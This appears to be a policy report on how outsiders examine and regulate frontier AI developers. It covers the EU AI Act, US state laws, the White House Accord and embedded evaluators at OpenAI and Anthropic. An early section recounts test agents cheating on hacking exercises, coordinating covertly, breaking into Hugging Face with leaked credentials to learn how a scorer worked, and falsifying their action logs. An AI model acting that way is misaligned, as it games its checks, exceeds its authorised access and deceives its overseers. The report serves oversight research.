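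| Records of delayed or stopped work | Whether safety concerns ever outweigh a deadline | No such records appear in METR's summary of what the four companies provided |
| Anonymous staff surveys | Whether employees feel able to object | Informal polls at Anthropic about productivity, not culture |
| Handling of internal warnings | Whether managers act on bad news | Whistleblowing policies and some companies' answers about them |

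Most of what outsiders obtained is therefore only indirect evidence about culture or staffing. They also cannot always publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Each kind of evidence can also mislead. A company can reduce its vacancies by abolishing the empty posts. If it doubles the computing power for safety research while tripling the total, safety's share falls from, say, 6 percent to 4 percent, even though the researchers have more than before. An assessor would have to ask whether the additional computing power was enough for the additional risks. The company might also count ordinary product work as safety research.

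A company may never have delayed a release because it had no reason to, or because its safety staff lose every argument. The assessor could learn more by reading every case in which someone asked for a delay and seeing what managers decided. Similarly, 40 internal warnings in a year may be a better sign than two, because employees at a company with only two may have given up on raising concerns. The assessor could trace each warning in a sample to a decision.

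Surveys work best with many respondents, as in the study of American nuclear plants. On a team of only 12 people, the manager may recognise who wrote each complaint, so an honest employee has a reason to answer cautiously. Outside interviewers who report only general themes might learn more from such a team.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

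OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of them may have been impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Many agents given impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat.

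OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they shared a store of software packages and discovered that they could leave messages in it. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own exercise to collect information for the group.

The agents worked out how to generate the proof without breaking in. But they predicted that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The agents sought Hugging Face's data in case it showed how the scorer worked, and the next day they were running their own software on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which ended on 13 July when Hugging Face cut off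 their access.

The agents attacked another company to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the exercise did not have. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined did this at least once, in what appeared to be small experiments.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessor who tested only OpenAI's products would have had no reason to examine that model.

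### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for companies to keep records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They accepted no payment.

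OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The first visit lasted two days. The investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 records. The investigators spent six days on site in total and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

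To check that the final set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. The extra visits improved the report considerably, but the investigators had no right to them. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to publish with much less evidence.

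Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

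When OpenAI announced longer outside assessments in November, the magazine Mother Jones criticised the limits on the assessors' access and called the six-day investigation "not exactly a complete study". The criticism of the AI analysis is fair, though the realistic alternative was to leave nearly all the records unread. The restrictions on the questions limited what the public could learn about OpenAI as an organisation more than the AI analysis did. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

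The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the agents had acquired this behaviour in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

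They therefore produced a detailed account of what the agents did and thought, but could establish little about what the people responsible for the agents decided. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software store they later used to communicate. The investigation did not establish who at OpenAI knew about these events before the exercises began in July, whether anyone warned against going ahead, or who decided to launch the exercises.

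## What AI laws and the White House Accord let outsiders examine and order, 2025 to 2026

The investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could ask only the questions the company had agreed to. New laws in Europe and the United States give some outsiders stronger rights, but most concern what a developer must publish or report. Only the European Union's AI Act lets an overseer order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market.

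### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

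The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including the source code. The Act has no provision for the developer to choose or pay the experts.

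The Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The Commission may discuss the problem with the developer before requesting a measure, and the developer can offer its own commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding. This combines steps 4 and 5 on the scale of intervention, since the developer designs the remedy and the Commission decides whether it is good enough. Withdrawing a model is step 6.

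But the power to withdraw a model concerns its place on the European market, so it is poorly suited to a training run that has gone wrong, or to a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Act also does not directly address safety culture or the size of a safety team, which are covered in a separate document that developers can choose to sign.

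### The Code of Practice and "healthy risk culture"

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. One commitment in its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who provides assurance that it is adequate. Companies must also give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.

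The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists possible signs of one, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Another sign is that the company does not dismiss, demote, give bad performance reviews to or otherwise retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

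These are examples, so a company that never surveys its staff has not necessarily broken its commitment. The wording on resources is also open-ended. The company in the earlier invented case, with eight people for 12 posts, would have to explain why eight were appropriate for the risk, much as a British nuclear site must justify its staffing baseline. But the British regulator has decades of experience in challenging such explanations.

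A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission focuses on whether the developer keeps its commitments. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another adequate way that it meets them. Signing creates no separate penalties, so a signatory that neglects its risk culture loses a convenient proof of compliance but can be fined only for breaching the Act.

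Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on culture and resources. The Future of Life Institute has doubts about xAI's safety team, so xAI would be a good test of whether the Commission takes that commitment seriously.

### Published promises in California and New York

California's governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also cover "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the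 rest, though the company decides what those practices are.

SB 53's strongest provision requires the developer to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company in the invented case had published its promise to review serious alerts within 24 hours, a three-day backlog would be a violation, even though the statute doesn't mention alerts or reviewers. The company could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

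This gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "within 24 hours" with "promptly" before anything goes wrong, because a vague framework is harder to violate. SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework for being too weak.

California also receives information that the public does not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is a weak form of step 2, because the company writes the summary and SB 53 does not expressly let the office demand the assessment itself.

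The whistleblower provisions relate more directly to safety culture. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. From 2027 the attorney general will publish combined, anonymous information about employees' reports to the state. This could give outsiders some of the evidence they have lacked about internal warnings.

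These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They clearly cover the head of the monitoring team, but a product engineer who happens to see the alert queue may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, a court can intervene more directly for a covered employee than any regulator can. The employee can sue and ask for a temporary order, which could stop the company from dismissing them while the case continues. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court that intervened this way would be making a personnel decision, which belongs at step 7, but to protect one employee, not to run the safety team.

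New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit. New York assigns oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining organisations because it also supervises banks, but the RAISE Act does not give AI developers anything like a bank's examiners. The Act also has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts of the California and New York bills required independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement.

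### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act, including its own safety framework.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to address them. The report must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. This is the closest any of the American statutes comes to an audit of management. An auditor would have to consider both whether the company has appointed a head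 of safety and whether that person can delay a release.

Assessing controls also makes vague promises less useful to a developer. Suppose the company promises to review alerts "promptly" and takes three days. An auditor may be unable to call this a deviation, but can still report that the monitoring team has four vacancies and that its head has asked for staff six times without an answer. Illinois sets no standard for adequate staffing, so the auditor would have to explain why the staffing was a weakness.

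The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable for a document that would help someone steal a model, but if the developer applied them to ordinary staffing records, the auditor would find it harder to support a finding the developer disputed.

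Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the results. These rules would have solved only part of the problem in Gujarat, where pollution auditors also wanted to be hired again the next year. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or stop the auditor's staff from later working for the developer. But it requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest and the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may fill some of these gaps.

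Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state can also request the report, but only "with redactions". A different clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, though they did not explain how.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if the developer skips the audit, breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. But the developer has no duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations, so the audit is at step 3. Its influence will depend on whether investors, customers and the attorney general read the reports. If a report describes a broken promise, the attorney general has much of a case, but weak controls alone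 would mainly embarrass the company.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but Illinois has no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

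California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites these features as reasons that Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California. California's protection is stronger in one respect, because employees can sue under the AI law itself, whereas the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

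### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires frontier developers to have an audit. SB 813, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a way of designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. In July the bill still proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the final version a "voluntary flexible framework".

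A designated organisation can accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result, but it must have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. This rule protects the assessor from the company's influence. It does not directly stop the assessor from taking over some of the company's decisions, a danger that auditors' independence rules also address.

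A company might still hire one of these organisations to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The audit report could help either the company or the person suing it, depending on its findings.

The second law, AB 1405, addresses self-review more directly. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law must register with a California agency. According to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate a system, process or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register.

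But for each deficiency, the auditor must also, where appropriate, describe technical, operational or governance measures that would reasonably address it. Suppose an auditor recommends a second shift of alert reviewers, the company adds one, and the same auditor returns a year later. The ban probably does not apply, because the auditor did not design the shift in detail, but the auditor now has a reason to find that the shift works. Listing several possible remedies would reduce this risk and leave more of the decision to the company.

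Legislators also weakened one of the bill's rules on employment. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit. Justice Department monitors, by comparison, have to wait at least a year.

Both laws will matter more if California requires audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, called them a first step and said 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex (2026).

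### The White House Accord

The federal government has taken a less formal approach, reviewing frontier systems under the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June 2026. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates objected to a confidential process and asked President Trump to publish the framework. Without it, the public cannot tell what federal reviewers examine or what they do when they find a problem.

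On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text is public and commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
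2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports of internal and outside assessors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

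That summary is fair about enforcement but leaves out the auditor. OpenAI later cited the Accord when it explained its pilot of assessors working inside the company, so the commitment has had at least some practical use. But each company can decide what an outside audit means. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. The companies will develop standards at meetings among themselves. One company could give an auditor months of access to internal messages while another hired a firm to read its policies for a week, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

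The fourth layer is useful because an auditor who reports only to the chief executive depends on that person to pass on bad news. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to directors who are supposed to be independent and are responsible for making sure the company responds. This resembles the audit committee of an American public company, but without the laws and inspectors that make a financial auditor's report hard to ignore.

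State law could give the Accord some indirect force. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed its auditor had approved its safeguards could face a penalty. A company would also have to follow the four layers if it copied them into its published framework, but no signatory has to copy them, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

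The Accord would probably not exempt a company from state duties either. California and Illinois both let developers comply with a federal standard instead if it meets conditions including incident reporting at least as strict as the state's own. The Accord's four layers do not include incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate equivalent independent audits.

### Prescribing structure or requiring disclosure

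Developers have generally preferred laws that let them design their own organisation and describe it to the public. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, contrasting its disclosure duties with the prescriptive technical mandates of an earlier California bill. Meta refused to sign the European Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Accord's signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

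The IAEA also gives operators prime responsibility, but alongside a regulator with a veto. A developer that accepts prime responsibility without such a regulator cannot get the full benefit of the comparison.

The practical argument for flexibility is better. AI companies differ in size and structure, and their methods change quickly. A statute requiring 12 alert reviewers might be out of date within months, and the company would have to keep paying for 12 people even if it needed three or 40. A law requiring every company to have a chief safety officer would be easier to write, but a company could comply by giving the title to someone nobody consults.

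Critics of disclosure point to the company's conflict of interest. California's legislators found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, so SB 53 made reporting mandatory. Illinois went further because a mandatory report can still be wrong. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. A supporter of the Illinois law, quoted by the Daily Herald, warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability at ordinary people's expense.

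An audit can show that a process works as planned even if the plan is poor. If a company plans to review alerts within a week, its auditor may truthfully confirm that it does, but someone also has to be able to object that a week is too long.

The two voluntary documents are also the most specific about internal structure. The Code's provisions include defined responsibilities, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture, and the Accord's include an internal team and an independent board committee. The binding laws mostly leave these matters to the company. Having signed the Accord, the six companies can hardly argue that a board committee or an outside audit is impractical. They also acknowledge in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They could still argue that a statute would fix the details too early.

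A law could reasonably require a few arrangements that protect the flow of information, such as direct access to independent directors for auditors and a safe reporting channel for staff. An inspector can check whether these exist, and the company still decides how many people to hire and which projects to stop. For staffing, the British nuclear approach is more promising than a fixed number, because the company has to propose a level and defend it to someone who can disagree. None of the American laws gives anyone that role. The dispute over structure has drawn attention away from this gap, which matters more because a company with a bad plan can still comply with a disclosure rule, pass an audit and have a suitable organisation chart.

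The last column of the table gives the highest step of intervention that an outsider can reach under each text. Fines are not a separate step.

| Text | What outsiders can examine | Culture or staffing | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Can an outsider require a remedy? | Can an outsider stop work? | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, models and source code | Not named | The Commission evaluates or appoints experts | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | 6 |
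| EU Code of Practice | How a signatory keeps its commitments | Names both | The developer chooses outside evaluators of its models | Only under the AI Act | Only under the AI Act | 6, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Governance practices and whistleblowers | No assessor required | No, but the state can seek fines for broken promises | No | 3; 7 for a court in some retaliation cases |
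| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No whistleblower provisions | No assessor required | No, but the state can seek fines | No | 3 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls | Power of senior safety staff; whistleblowers | The developer chooses and pays | No, the auditor can only recommend | No | 3 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever an audit covers | Auditors may suggest governance measures | The developer may pay | No | No | 3, if there is an audit |
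| White House Accord | Whether safeguards work | Internal team and board committee | The developer chooses; payment left open | No, this is left to the board committee | No | 3, by invitation |

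## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, September to December 2026

The White House Accord leaves each company to decide what an outside assessment involves, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already made more specific promises. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and said Anthropic would do so. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the plan. He spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

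An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the company. OpenAI prefers the term "embedded assessor". Employee-level access means access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of staff doing similar work. Until recently, companies usually called in outsiders shortly before a model's launch, when most of the training was over. An embedded evaluator could instead read about a failed test in an internal discussion and ask the engineer about it the same afternoon.

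Neither promise gave evaluators a say in the companies' decisions. The argument that followed was about what evaluators could see, whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

### The evaluators' conditions

Six days after the pledges, a group of outside evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

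1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, which are free to publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
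4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties are an exception.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first and more than 200 by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, organizations that AI companies were about to embed or might embed later. These employees signed in a personal capacity, but they had an interest in better terms for evaluators. However, the first condition would cost evaluators money, since it rules out selling other services to the companies they assess.

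The Forum wants standard terms to replace private bargaining, and gives its own AEF-1 standard as an example. METR used AEF-1 for its May report on four companies. Readers can more easily see what an evaluator has given up if they can compare its terms with a shared standard, but nobody has to adopt AEF-1.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and train them, has made the most detailed case for deeper access. It points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test (Apollo Research, 2026). Evaluators therefore need to examine the model's internals and history as well as its answers.

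Training records are especially useful for interpreting test results. A model that never resists shutdown in tests may have learned to accept being shut down, or the company may have trained it on very similar tests, in which case the result shows little about how it would behave elsewhere. Evaluators can't tell which from the model's answers alone. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, used an example of this kind to explain why evaluators need training data, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Evaluators who have to request each document by name can't request ones they don't know about. Apollo wants access to all relevant data, logs and documents, including those a company would rather hide.

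On the worry about trade secrets, Apollo says an evaluator can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which supports the developer's claim without exposing the evidence. This works if readers trust the evaluator. Because outsiders cannot see the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's independence, which makes the first of the Forum's conditions more important.

Many safety researchers, including those at Apollo, think embedded observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is possible but speculative. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents were using by May, but could only have warned OpenAI's managers, who would still have decided whether to run the July exercises.

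### Faculty and the dispute over publication

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two had announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude models, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use them.

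Faculty therefore seems to fall short of the Forum's first condition, at least if the business of its owner, Accenture, counts as Faculty's. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron. The conflict does not mean Faculty will be lenient, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". But an evaluator without this commercial connection would not need to persuade anyone that the connection leaves its judgment unaffected.

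In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, although by 8 October Anthropic seemed more flexible with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would publish trade secrets or take them to competitors. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

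Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

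The companies conceded more in these replies than they seemed to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, a month after Amodei had rejected editorial control. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove the evidence for a conclusion can influence a report without approving the rest of the text.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

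On 15 October Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

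METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Because METR can report on practices as well as models, it can examine how Anthropic manages safety, including whether staff who raise concerns get a response.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving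 SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

It is reasonable to limit a new evaluator's access until it has shown that it can keep secrets. But this gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic reads its review before deciding whether to grant more access. An independent body could avoid this problem by making that decision based only on the evaluator's record of confidentiality.

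Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The working conditions are similar, but a bank legally cannot choose its examiners or withhold its most sensitive documents from them, and it has to correct any problem they formally identify. METR can only state its findings. It depends on Anthropic's goodwill for information, as the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs depended on the bank's, but it has none of the legal power that team hesitated to use.

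METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's freedom to publish its conclusions was valuable, but Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment, so readers had to take much of its argument on trust.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

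The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

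Korbak and Balesni connect their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both had also warned colleagues about new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, and Korbak believes these warnings were the real reason.

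Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved Signal for work, but said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI had earlier said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone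 outside the company and say they never received a written explanation.

Outsiders cannot determine whether the dismissal was justified. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing what it wants to protect, and a company can fairly dismiss someone who passes on trade secrets, even to a safety researcher. In either case, embedded evaluation suffers if employees do not know which conversations are safe. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but their fear would be a rational response to an unexplained dismissal. He also asked companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors, which would help OpenAI as much as its staff. California's whistleblower protections may not be an adequate substitute for such rules, because a technical conversation with METR may not count as a report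 under the law.

The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. They feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it announced a group of assessors that included METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well the company monitored its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found. The public received a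 broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations would examine models during training and internal use, which tests of finished products do not cover. The table shows how much their assignments differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff and time | Important condition |
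|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results; then how OpenAI monitors its models | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
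| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

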